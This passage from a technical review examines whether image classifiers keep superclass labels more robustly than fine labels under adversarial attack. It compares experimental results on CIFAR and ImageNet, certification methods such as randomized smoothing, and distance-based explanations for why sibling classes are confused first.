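| Highest outside logit minus highest inside logit | 28.2% | 24.5% | 1 min |
| Probability-weighted sum of logits | 26.3% | 21.7% | 1 min |
| Targeted, likeliest outside label only | 28.2% | 27.5% | 1 min |
| Targeted, five likeliest outside labels | 25.7% | 21.9% | 7 min |
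| Targeted, all outside labels | 25.4% | 20.6% | 138 min |

The full search lowers coarse accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 25.4%, close to the 24.6% that Ma and colleagues found with a different network. A single run targeting the label outside the superclass that the network ranked most likely before the attack lowers it to 28.2%, and trying the other 94 labels removes less than 3 points more. So for most pictures that the attack can move out of their superclass, targeting that one label is enough.

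In this experiment, Kumano and colleagues stopped every attack as soon as the predicted superclass was wrong. This gave an unusual advantage to the attack aimed only at the fine label, because any superclass error along the way counted, even one that later steps might have undone. If that attack had run to its last step, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, coarse accuracy would probably have been somewhat higher than 43.1%, and the drop to 25.4% correspondingly larger.

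Changing the attack's objective lowers coarse accuracy less on ImageNet, from 26.1% to 20.6%, largely because the superclasses are small. Kumano and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes into 558 superclasses, an average of 1.79 classes each. Many superclasses must therefore contain only one class, and for these, fine-label and coarse-label attacks have the same goal. The small superclasses may also explain why summed cross-entropy lowers coarse accuracy somewhat on ImageNet, since it becomes the ordinary loss when a superclass has only one class.

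They report only superclass accuracies, so their results can't show how much higher coarse robust accuracy is than fine robust accuracy. Ma and colleagues' figures are the best available for that comparison.

### How much of the gap comes from the attacker's objective?

Ma and colleagues ran the same search on CIFAR-10 and on the 25-class subset of CIFAR-100. Standard networks again fall to 0% on both. The table compares the robust networks, using 20 steps of PGD per run and a budget of 0.5 for L2 or 8/255 for L-infinity. The last column is the share of the apparent gap between coarse and fine accuracy that disappears when the attacker aims at the superclass.

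| Label set and training | Fine accuracy, fine-label attack | Coarse accuracy, fine-label attack | Coarse accuracy, coarse-label attack | Share of gap that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 21.4% | 37.8% | 24.6% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 26.7% | 41.5% | 30.0% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial (L2) | 36.4% | 53.8% | 43.6% | 58% |
| Subset, adversarial | 24.1% | 70.7% | 42.2% | 61% |
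| Subset, TRADES | 28.4% | 69.6% | 48.0% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 47.7% | 87.4% | 72.0% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.9% | 88.2% | 79.8% | 21% |

On full CIFAR-100 with L-infinity attacks, the attacker's objective explains about four-fifths of the apparent gap between coarse and fine accuracy. A large gap remains on the other two label sets. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still predicts the right group for 72.0% of pictures when the attacker tries every class in the other group, which is 24 points above its fine accuracy. On the subset, the remaining gap is 18 points.

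In the table's CIFAR-100 results, the attacker can change the fine label of 78.6% of pictures (counting those the network gets wrong anyway) and the superclass of 75.4%. By the ordering, every picture whose superclass the attacker can change is also one whose fine label it can change. So when the attacker can change the fine label, it can also change the superclass about 96% of the time. The figure is 76% on the subset and 53% on CIFAR-10.

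The subset is again the closest comparison to full CIFAR-100, and the fine accuracies under attack are similar (24.1% and 21.4%). But the subset's coarse accuracy under the coarse-label attack is nearly 18 points higher. Its superclasses look less alike, and the attacker has only 20 classes outside the true superclass to aim for, compared with 95 on the full set. The experiments change both at once, so they don't show which matters more.

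The CIFAR-10 rows also show that coarse accuracy under a fine-label attack is a poor guide to which network has the more robust superclasses. Adversarial training and TRADES are less than a point apart under the fine-label attack, but TRADES is ahead by almost 8 points under the coarse-label attack. The ranking can even reverse. Ma and colleagues also trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training. Its coarse accuracy is lower than the larger network's under the fine-label attack (84.1% against 87.4%) but higher under the coarse-label attack (77.4% against 72.0%).

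Results on the small network also suggest that a single untargeted run can be nearly as strong as a full search. When the attack's loss included both the ordinary fine-label loss and the logarithm of the summed superclass probability, coarse accuracy fell to 78.0%, almost as low as under the full search.

### How certain is the remaining gap?

The remaining 3-point gap on CIFAR-100 is uncertain because the 24.6% coarse accuracy was measured on 1,000 pictures, which gives it a 95% margin of about 2.7 points either way. The fine accuracy comes from the whole test set. From sampling error alone, the true difference between these two attack results could be anything from almost nothing to about 6 points. Longer searches leave a similar gap, with Ma and colleagues reporting 24.0% coarse accuracy and 20.9% fine accuracy at 200 steps per run.

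They also measured fine accuracy with a weaker attack, using one untargeted run per picture for the fine label but up to 95 targeted runs for the superclass. A stronger fine-label attack would probably lower fine accuracy and so widen the gap. Results from the vision-language networks of Dong and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. Replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the average fine accuracy of one robust network by 1.3 points at a budget of 1/255. At 4/255, the drop ranged from 1.8 to 4.3 points across five networks. If the same happened on CIFAR-100, the real gap would be a few points larger than the measured one, and the attacker's objective would explain somewhat less than four-fifths of it.

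Neither problem undermines the results on the subset and CIFAR-10. Their remaining gaps of 18 to 31 points are far larger than any plausible sampling error, and a stronger fine-label attack could only widen them. A stronger coarse-label attack could narrow them, but Kumano and colleagues tried 19 alternatives to the full search on CIFAR-100, and none lowered coarse accuracy more than the full search did.

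Dong and colleagues used AutoAttack against the vision-language model TeCoA both to change the fine label and to change the superclass. Under the fine-label attack, average superclass accuracy was 55.3% and fine accuracy was 37.6%. Under the superclass attack, average superclass accuracy was 47.2%, which reduces the gap between coarse and fine accuracy from about 18 points to about 10. The proof of the ordering does not cover this case, because the superclasses have their own texts and the network could match an oak with "oak" but not with "tree".

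In Dong and colleagues' averages, TeCoA loses about 24% of its clean superclass accuracy under the superclass attack and about 29% of its clean fine-label accuracy under the fine-label attack. By this measure, its superclass predictions are slightly more robust than its fine-label ones. The paper's conclusion that training against fine-label attacks fails to make the superclass robust is therefore stronger than these averages support.

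### Animals, vehicles and other very different groups

The CIFAR-10 result may hide a difference between changing vehicles into animals and changing animals into vehicles. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) attacked a robust ResNet-18 using PGD with 20 steps at 8/255 and recorded in a matrix how often each class was changed into each of the others. The success rate of changing a vehicle into an animal fell to almost zero. The experiments included both untargeted and targeted attacks, and the meaning of this rate depends on which kind produced it. An untargeted attack would only show that the predictions usually ended up at another vehicle, while a targeted one would show that the attacker could hardly ever turn a vehicle into an animal even by trying.

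If the targeted version also held for the network of Ma and colleagues, nearly all of its coarse errors would be animals classified as vehicles. The attacker can make the network get the superclass wrong for 28% of all CIFAR-10 test pictures, and animals make up 60% of the test set, so the network would have to classify about 47% of the animal pictures as vehicles. That is possible, since Tian and colleagues also found animals much easier to attack than vehicles, but Ma and colleagues don't report animal-to-vehicle and vehicle-to-animal errors separately.

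Making the coarse groups very different from each other does not protect a standard network's coarse label. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attacked a two-stage system for 393 ImageNet classes. One network assigns the picture to one of eight broad categories (fish, bird, reptile, clothes, food, vehicle, electrical device or dog), then a separate network for that category picks the fine label. The coarse network is 96% accurate on clean pictures. PGD changed the coarse label of all 1,000 pictures it was run on. The largest colour change in each picture averaged about 1% of the picture's highest colour value.

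Their own attack instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores how much each pixel contributes to a given answer. The attacker looks for a change that lowers the pixels' contribution to the original category and raises their contribution to the runner-up. In one example, the relevant pixels shifted from a car to the person sitting in it, and the answer changed from "vehicle" to "clothes". This suggests that a classifier can confuse two very different coarse groups when a picture contains something from both. The attack changed the coarse label of 87.1% of pictures at a budget of 10/255 and 99.3% at 40/255.

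The attacks always succeeded against the coarse label, but they needed a larger change to the picture than they did for the fine label. Heidarizadeh and colleagues also used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The L2 norm of the change averaged 0.45% of the picture's own norm for the coarse label and 0.20% for the fine label. The boundary between broad categories therefore appears to be more than twice as far away as the boundary between fine labels, even though none of the networks they tested was adversarially trained. Different networks make the coarse and fine decisions in this system, so part of the difference could come from the networks rather than the categories. Still, the result shows that a coarse accuracy of 0% at a fixed budget can hide a difference in distance.

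Attacking only the coarse network in a system that has a separate one isn't always the best way to lower coarse accuracy. Ma and colleagues built a system that multiplies the probabilities from a coarse network by those from several fine ones. It predicts the fine label with the highest product, whose superclass may not be the coarse network's first choice. With adversarially trained parts, attacking the coarse network left 30.0% coarse accuracy on CIFAR-100, while attacking the whole system left 24.4%. With standard parts, attacking the coarse network was more effective, leaving 0% compared with 3.3%. The attacks also differed in length, with 20 steps for the coarse network and 200 for the whole system. A fair test of such a system should use both attacks and count a picture as robust only if it survives both.

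### Aiming at different levels of a deep tree

On iNaturalist-H, the attacker can choose how distant a mistake to aim for. Besides the node-based attack, Jeanneret and colleagues tested one that compares the true species only with its close relatives. In the closest version, the loss includes only species of the same genus, so the attack favours mild mistakes. The table shows results for the network trained at a budget of 4/255, under 50 steps of each PGD-style attack. The last column is calculated the same way as for ordinary PGD earlier.

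| Attack | Species accuracy | Average mistake | Average height of new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 3.21 | – |
| Aimed at species of the same genus | 14.6% | 2.98 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary PGD | 12.3% | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| Node-based, aimed at a different order | 16.4% | 3.41 | 4.3 |

The severity of the new mistakes closely follows the attacker's objective, with an average height of 2.0, 3.2 or 4.3 for the same network on the same pictures. The more severe mistakes are also harder to cause. The node-based attack lowers species accuracy by 15 points, compared with 19 for ordinary PGD. If the attacker aims even higher in the tree, at the level just below the root, species accuracy falls by only 8 points, to 23.1%.

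Jeanneret and colleagues also combined the node-based loss with AutoAttack, again aiming at a different order. This raised the average mistake much further, to 4.32 for the same network. For the networks trained at 6/255 and 8/255, it reached 4.63 and 4.92, compared with 3.44 and 3.71 under ordinary PGD. At the largest budget, the average mistake is not far from the value of about 5.5 for a species drawn at random.

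But the two attacks also altered different sets of pictures. Ordinary PGD altered only pictures the classifier had assigned to the right species, whereas the combined attack altered every picture assigned to the right order, including those where the species was already wrong. At 4/255 the combined attack left species accuracy at 16.7%, about the same as the node-based attack alone, so it didn't cause more new species errors. Most of the extra severity must come from worsening mistakes the classifier was already making. If the new mistakes were as severe as in the table, the average height of the existing ones would have risen from 3.21 to about 4.3.

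A higher average mistake severity also does not necessarily mean a lower coarse robust accuracy. Jeanneret and colleagues do not report how many pictures keep the right order under these attacks, so the iNaturalist-H results can't be used to work out accuracy at each level of the tree. They do show that these attacks can raise the average severity above the steady value of about 3.2 seen under ordinary PGD.

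## Can robustness be proved for the coarse label when it cannot for the fine one?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a superclass is robust, so the coarse accuracies measured under attack are only upper estimates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given distance alters the prediction, including changes that no known attack would find. Most certification methods are conservative, so they sometimes fail to prove robustness for pictures that are robust. The share of pictures that are both classified correctly and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound.

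### Certifying a prediction with random noise

Exact proofs are only feasible for fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit by certifying a new classifier built from the network. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and returns the class the network predicts most often. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value.

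Suppose the top class gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up gets pB. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change whose L2 norm is below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

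The formula comes from a worst case. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the noisy copies move with it, and some may cross into regions where the network gives a different answer. The top class loses the most votes when its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement, and its share then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These two shares are equal when d = R, so at any smaller distance the top class still has the larger share.

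The true vote shares are unknown and must be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set pB to 1 − pA, as if all the other votes went to a single rival, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). The procedure abstains if the lower bound for pA is not above one half. On ImageNet, it certified 49% of 500 sampled pictures as correct at an L2 radius of 0.5, taking 110 seconds per picture.

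### Adding the votes for sibling classes

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier that casts the votes, so the classifier can be a network followed by a look-up table that maps fine labels to coarse ones. A vote for "oak" or "maple" then counts as a vote for "trees", so a superclass can be certified even when the votes are split among its members.

Take a picture of an oak with σ = 0.5. Suppose 45% of the noisy copies are classified as oak, 40% as maple, 5% as other trees and 10% as something outside the superclass. For the fine label, the runner-up is maple:

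R = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.40)) ≈ 0.03

For the superclass, the votes for trees add up to 90%, and the rival has at most 10%:

R = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.10)) ≈ 0.64

The coarse radius is about twenty times the fine one. In practice the gap would be even larger, because Cohen and colleagues' procedure would abstain on a fine label with only 45% of the votes. With 100,000 noisy copies, it could certify a radius of about 0.63 for the superclass.

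Adding votes helps here because the runner-up class is in the same superclass as the top class. If the 40% had gone to "mushroom" instead of "maple", trees would have only 50% of the votes and the procedure would abstain on the superclass too. But the coarse radius it certifies is never smaller than the fine one, since a superclass always has at least as many votes as any of its members.

### Choosing the level for each pixel

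Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, apply this idea to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. An earlier method, SegCertify, certifies each pixel whose top class has more than a fixed share τ of the votes and abstains on the rest. Anani and colleagues found that the votes on abstained pixels were often split among related classes, such as dirt, grass, gravel and sand. Their method, AdaptiveCertify, can certify such a pixel under a broader label, such as "ground".

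AdaptiveCertify works in two stages:

- It runs a first batch of noisy copies and averages the network's class probabilities for each pixel. If the two highest averages are close together, it assigns the pixel to a coarser level of the hierarchy.
- It then runs a fresh batch, counts the votes at the chosen level, and certifies the label if a statistical test shows that its share exceeds τ.

The second batch has to be fresh because choosing the level and testing it on the same votes would make the result look more certain than it is. The test also corrects for the large number of pixels, so the chance of even one false certificate in a picture stays below a set limit.

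Anani and colleagues compared the two methods on 200 images from each of four data sets. Cityscapes and ACDC contain street scenes, and PASCAL-Context and COCO-Stuff-10K contain more varied images. The table shows results for a noise level of 0.33, a τ of 0.75 and a certified L2 radius of 0.22.

| Data set | Pixels abstained on, SegCertify → AdaptiveCertify | Certified information gain, SegCertify → AdaptiveCertify |
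|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 14% → 10% | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| ACDC | 27% → 22% | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| PASCAL-Context | 31% → 26% | 0.46 → 0.48 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 28% → 18% | 0.52 → 0.54 |

Allowing a coarser label removes between about a sixth and just over a third of the abstentions. Most of the pixels that SegCertify can't certify remain uncertified, either because the votes are split between unrelated classes or because the method did not choose a coarse enough level. At a much larger radius of 0.82, with more noise and a stricter τ, abstentions on COCO-Stuff-10K fall from 61% to 50%.

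### The cost in specificity

Abstentions alone are a poor measure of success, since a method could certify every pixel as "everything" and never abstain. Anani and colleagues therefore score each correct certified label by how specific it is. With |Y| fine labels in total, and G of them under the certified label, the score is

1 − log G / log |Y|

Certified information gain is the average score over all pixels, where a correct fine label scores 1 and the root of the hierarchy, a wrong label or an abstention scores 0. A certified CIFAR-100 superclass of five classes scores 0.65. In CIFAR-10, "vehicle" scores 0.40 and "animal" only 0.22, so the label set with the highest coarse accuracy under attack also has the least informative coarse labels.

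The gains in the table look much smaller on this score. On COCO-Stuff-10K, AdaptiveCertify's abstention rate is 10 percentage points lower, but its certified information gain is only 0.02 higher. The newly certified labels are less specific, and some are wrong. Anani and colleagues also tuned the method's thresholds to maximise this score, so small differences in it deserve some caution. The fall in abstentions is more reliable, because moving a pixel to a coarser level can only add to its label's votes.

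A coarse certificate is most useful when the user can act on the coarse label. For example, a car's control system may need only the label "drivable" for a region. A biologist who needs the species may find a certificate for "bird" little more useful than an abstention.

### Certifying against selected mistakes

A certificate can keep the fine labels instead of merging classes, and ignore some of the mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a cost matrix, a table with one entry for each true class and each wrong prediction. An entry of 0 means the mistake does not matter. To certify superclasses, one would enter 0 for every pair of classes in the same superclass and 1 for every other pair.

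For each wrong class that would be a serious mistake, Zhang and Evans compute a lower bound on the true class's logit minus the wrong class's logit, over all input changes within an L-infinity limit. If every bound is positive, no change within that limit can cause a serious mistake. Exact bounds would take too much computation, so Zhang and Evans replace the network's possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to search. As a result, the method can fail to certify an input that is actually robust, and it only works for small networks. They tested it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

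Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend cost matrices to larger networks. They keep the formula for the smoothed radius but take pB from the likeliest *costly* class instead of the overall runner-up. In the oak example, if all the outside votes went to "mushroom", this radius would be

R = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.10)) ≈ 0.29

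This radius is much larger than the fine radius of 0.03 but smaller than the 0.64 from adding votes. The certificate still compares "oak" alone with "mushroom", so the votes for "maple" do not increase the radius. However, it applies to a smoothed classifier that returns a fine label, so the user gets a specific answer and a guarantee about its superclass.

Smoothing can also be combined with adversarial training. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier during training and then trains the network on noisy copies of the attacked pictures. SmoothAdv certified more pictures than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

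Xin and colleagues certified a SmoothAdv network on CIFAR-10 against several sets of mistakes, but not against the set of mistakes between superclasses. At an L2 radius of 0.5, they certified 27.1% of cat pictures against all nine wrong classes, 38.7% against bird, deer and dog, and 57.1% against dog alone. More pictures can be certified when fewer mistakes count, but bird, deer and dog are all in the same superclass as cat. A superclass certificate for cats would only have to rule out the four vehicle classes. It would hold for at least 27.1% of the cat pictures, and probably for many more, since attacks mostly turn animals into other animals.

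The test by Xin and colleagues that comes closest to a coarse label used HAM10k, a collection of skin lesion pictures. They grouped its seven lesion types as benign or malignant. A SmoothAdv network achieved certified robustness on only 11.4% of the cost-sensitive pictures, and their own training method achieved it on 34.4%. Merging seven types into two groups did not make the label easy to certify, perhaps because the two groups look alike and malignant pictures are rare.

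Other work considers how severe a mistake is. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for proving that the expected difference in meaning between the predicted and true labels stays small under attack. This measure is closer to the average severity of mistakes in a deep label tree than to accuracy at one level. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) argues that verification in general should do more than classify actions as "safe" or "unsafe", since some unsafe actions may be marginal and others severe.

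### A certificate for the superclasses of CIFAR-100

Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, certify the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 directly, without adding noise. Their method bounds how fast the difference between any two logits can change as the picture changes. If the logits for "oak" and "maple" both exceed every other logit by more than a permitted change to the picture could erase, the top label will remain oak or maple. Both are trees, so the superclass cannot change.

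They trained one network for ordinary certificates and another for certificates that allow any set of labels within one superclass. At an L2 budget of 0.141, the first network reached a certified accuracy of 28.1% and the second reached 32.3%. The share of pictures that the method could not certify fell from 64.0% to 59.9%.

The coarse certificate therefore gains only about 4 points, although this probably understates the difference between the two levels. The second network's score requires the true fine label to be in the certified set, so a pine certified as "oak or maple" counts as a failure even though its superclass is right. The method also has to prove that the whole set of top labels stays the same, although proving that the highest one is always a tree would be enough. But the two networks were trained differently, so not all of the gain comes from the easier certificate.

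Leino and Fredrikson also trained a network to certify sets of up to five labels without giving it any information about the superclasses. For 78% of the pictures it could certify, the set fell within one superclass. This suggests that the labels that are hardest for a network to separate are often in the same superclass. But a set with only one label always falls within one superclass, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the sets were of that kind.

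### Why smoothed certificates do not apply to the original network

The certificates of Leino and Fredrikson and of Zhang and Evans apply to the network itself, but a smoothed certificate applies only to the majority vote, so the original network can still fail on the same picture.

The smoothed classifier's certificate does not carry over to the original network, because the votes come from pictures far outside the certified radius. Noise with σ = 0.5 across the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR picture typically has an L2 norm of about 28, but the certificate in the oak example covers changes of only up to 0.64. The original network could classify every picture within 0.64 of the clean one as a truck, and the vote shares would hardly change. The smoothed classifier would still be certified for "trees", although the original network would get even the clean picture wrong. Cohen and colleagues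 prove that the two classifiers are identical when the original is a two-class linear one, but deep networks are not linear.

A smoothed certificate therefore can't serve as the lower estimate for the adversarially trained networks whose coarse accuracy Ma and colleagues measured under attack. Smoothing those networks would create new classifiers, which might be inaccurate because a network's votes are useful only if it classifies very noisy pictures well. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures for this reason.

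The certificate and the attacks also use different norms. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes to a CIFAR picture with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, well beyond the certified radius of 0.64, which only covers L-infinity budgets of up to about 3/255. The smoothed classifier in the example would therefore have no guarantee against the attacks used in most of the CIFAR-100 experiments.

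## Why do sibling classes get confused first?

An attack works by moving a picture across a decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible pictures where the network's answer changes. If a picture of an oak lies close to the boundary with "maple" and far from the boundary with "truck", an attacker who can make only small changes to the picture can reach "maple" but not "truck". Sibling classes would then get confused first because their pictures lie closer to the boundaries between them.

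### A model with two coordinates

Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The average of x₁ is +3 in one superclass and −3 in the other. Each superclass has two fine labels, and the average of x₂ is +1 for one and −1 for the other. Both numbers vary independently around their averages, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The four fine labels are equally common.

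The best classifier for clean pictures reads off the two signs. The sign of x₁ gives the superclass, and the two signs together give the fine label. Take a picture for which both averages are positive. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can flip the superclass unless x₁ is greater than ε, so

coarse robust accuracy = Φ(3 − ε)

where Φ gives the share of the standard normal curve that lies below a point. To flip the fine label, the attacker can spend the whole budget on either number, so both must be greater than ε:

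fine robust accuracy = Φ(3 − ε) × Φ(1 − ε)

The last column of the table shows coarse accuracy when the attacker wants only a wrong fine label and crosses whichever boundary is nearer.

| L2 budget | Fine robust accuracy | Coarse robust accuracy | Coarse accuracy under the fine-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 13% | 84% | 95% |

Fine robust accuracy falls sharply while coarse robust accuracy is still high, because it takes a smaller perturbation to reach a sibling class than a class with a different coarse label. Larger budgets lower coarse robust accuracy too, and a budget of 4 would cut it to 16%. The gap between the two accuracies therefore widens and then narrows as the budget grows, from 16 points on clean pictures to 71 points at a budget of 2 and back to 16 points at a budget of 4.

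### Why CIFAR-100 departs from the model

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy is about 21% for the fine label and 25% for the coarse label when each is measured under an attack designed to change that label. A large attack budget alone can't explain why these accuracies are so close, because in the model, a budget that cuts coarse robust accuracy to 25% leaves fine robust accuracy at about 0.1%.

One difference is that the model has one sibling and two outside classes for each fine label, while CIFAR-100 has four siblings and 95 outside classes. Suppose an attacker can change the prediction to any given sibling for 20% of pictures and to any given outside class for 2%, independently of the others. The attacker can then change it to at least one sibling for 59% of pictures and to at least one outside class for 85%. So each sibling can be easier to confuse with the true class than any outside class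 is, even when it is easy to move the prediction out of the superclass.

In CIFAR-100, the class that looks most like the true one is also sometimes outside the superclass, as with trains and streetcars.

The model's two coordinates are also independent, so a picture's distance from one boundary is unrelated to its distance from the other. In real data, a clear and typical picture is probably far from every boundary, and an unclear one is close to many. The same pictures would then survive both attacks. This fits the finding that an attacker who can change a CIFAR-100 picture's fine label can also change its superclass about 96% of the time. No experiment has measured how much each of these three differences contributes.

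CIFAR-10 fits the model more closely because it has few outside classes and only two groups, animals and vehicles, which look clearly different. Its gap under the two attacks is also much larger, at 24 points.

### Measured distances to the boundary

Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues, in *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, measured these distances on CIFAR-10 for a small network with standard training. They used targeted PGD to look for the smallest L2 change that gives a picture a different predicted label, and the smallest that moves its prediction out of a whole group of labels. Some groupings were based on meaning, and others followed the data set's alphabetical class order. The number of siblings in the table follows from the size of the groups.

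| Groups | Average number of siblings | Mean change needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (any wrong label counts) | 0 | 0.149 |
| Animals; airplane and ship; automobile and truck | 3.4 | 0.216 |
| Three groups in alphabetical order | 2.4 | 0.171 |
| Airplane and bird; automobile, ship and truck; cat and dog; deer, frog and horse | 1.6 | 0.182 |
| Four groups in alphabetical order | 1.6 | 0.168 |

Moving an input out of a group based on meaning takes a 45% larger change than causing any misclassification does. Grouping classes alphabetically also increases the required change, by 15%, because any grouping rules out some of the attacker's targets. If the nearest wrong class is in the same group, the attacker has to change the input more, and grouping can never reduce the change required. Part of any gap between coarse and fine robustness therefore comes from grouping alone.

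The comparison between the two three-group divisions is not quite fair, because the animal group is large and rules out more targets. The two four-group divisions have the same group sizes. With these, the alphabetical groups raise the distance by 0.019 and the meaningful ones by 0.033, so grouping alone accounts for more than half of the increase. The true share may be smaller, since some alphabetical groups happen to be meaningful, such as the one consisting of dog, frog and horse.

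Grouping classes by meaning makes more difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The mean change needed to cause any error is 0.399. Moving a picture out of its group takes a mean change of 0.424 when the classes are split into three groups in numerical order, and 0.588 when the three groups keep similar clothes together, such as sandals, sneakers and boots.

Alkhouri and colleagues also searched for the grouping of CIFAR-10 classes that makes it hardest to push an image out of its group, relative to pushing it into another class in the same group. With four groups, the best division separates animals from vehicles. With three, it puts airplanes and ships in the same group as cats, birds, deer and frogs. An attacker can therefore need a relatively small change to move an image between classes that aren't close in meaning.

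The distances are upper estimates, because PGD may miss the smallest change. They also come from networks with standard training. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, all the CIFAR-10 distances are well below the common L2 budget of 0.5, so an attack with that budget can make a standard network get both the coarse and fine labels wrong.

### Where the errors go

If distance explains the confusions, classifiers under attack should mostly mistake images for neighbouring classes. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* gives confusion matrices under attack for both a standard and a robust ResNet-18.

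The matrices show blocks that match the division into animals and vehicles, especially for the robust network, whose predictions change fairly easily from one animal to another. The near-zero rate of change from vehicles to animals was measured under the untargeted attack, so it doesn't show that an attack targeting an animal class would fail. The paper's discussion gives no success rates for the targeted attacks.

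The paper takes the blocks as a sign that robustness improves a network's ability to classify by hierarchy. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give this little support, because their standard network's mistakes under an untargeted attack stayed in the right group about as often as the adversarially trained network's.

Other robust CIFAR-10 networks show similar patterns. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) found that an adversarially trained network confused vehicles with each other more often than with animals. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) attacked 19 models trained to be robust. The attacks often failed to change the labels of airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks, but they changed the labels of most birds, cats, deer and dogs. Those four animals each look similar to several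 other CIFAR-10 classes.

Confusion matrices show which classes get mixed up, but not whether a class is hard because similar classes are present. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this by keeping one class fixed and changing the others. They trained one robust five-class network on cats and four other animals, and another on the same cat pictures and four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy in the first network and the highest in the second. The difference must therefore come from the other classes.

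When the test was repeated with pairs of classes, birds were hardest to classify against deer, easier against horses and easiest against trucks. In a robust network, birds are also closest to deer, farther from horses and farthest from trucks. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, those with a shorter average distance to the others tended to have lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy showed no such relationship with how much the pictures within a class varied.

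Lee and colleagues analyze a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes, much like one coordinate of the model above. The attacker's budget ε appears in their error formulas only as a subtraction from half the distance between the class averages. A budget of 1 therefore reduces a half-distance of 3 by a third, but reduces a half-distance of 1 to zero. They prove that the error on the harder class falls steadily as the classes move apart, with or without an attack.

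The proposed method, DAFA, uses these distances during training. For each pair of classes, it raises the training weight and the perturbation budget of the harder class and lowers those of the easier one. The change is larger for similar classes, where similarity is the average probability that the network gives to one class on pictures of the other. To raise the weight of cats, for example, DAFA takes more weight from dogs than from trucks.

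The results for ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 fit the distance explanation. *DAFA* raised the robust accuracy of the worst class from 21.3% to 30.5%, while average robust accuracy fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%. An earlier method, which limits the training of each class according to its accuracy without accounting for similarity between classes, reached 25.8% for the worst class and 44.7% on average. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. On CIFAR-100, *DAFA* raised the worst class's robust accuracy only from 1.3% to 2.3%.

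*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that different networks trained on CIFAR-100 have very similar patterns of class accuracy. This suggests that some classes are hard because of their images rather than a particular network design. The paper conjectures that a class has low accuracy when another class has very similar features. It concludes that most confusions happen within superclasses. This is true of the most frequently confused pairs, but not of mistakes under attack as a whole in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

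### Do fine labels depend on fragile features?

Sibling classes may also get confused first because adversarial training changes which cues a network uses. An oak and a maple may differ only in small details that an attacker can easily alter. Training would then lead the network to stop using those details and rely on cues, such as the general shape of a tree, that indicate only the superclass.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the idea of a fragile cue a precise form. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

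E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after the attacker makes the worst permitted change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. In the two-coordinate model, the first average is 3 for the coarse cue x₁ and 1 for the fine cue x₂, and an attack reduces each by ε. The fine cue stops being robust at ε = 1 and the coarse cue at ε = 3. The two explanations are the same in this model because a cue is fragile when the class averages lie close together.

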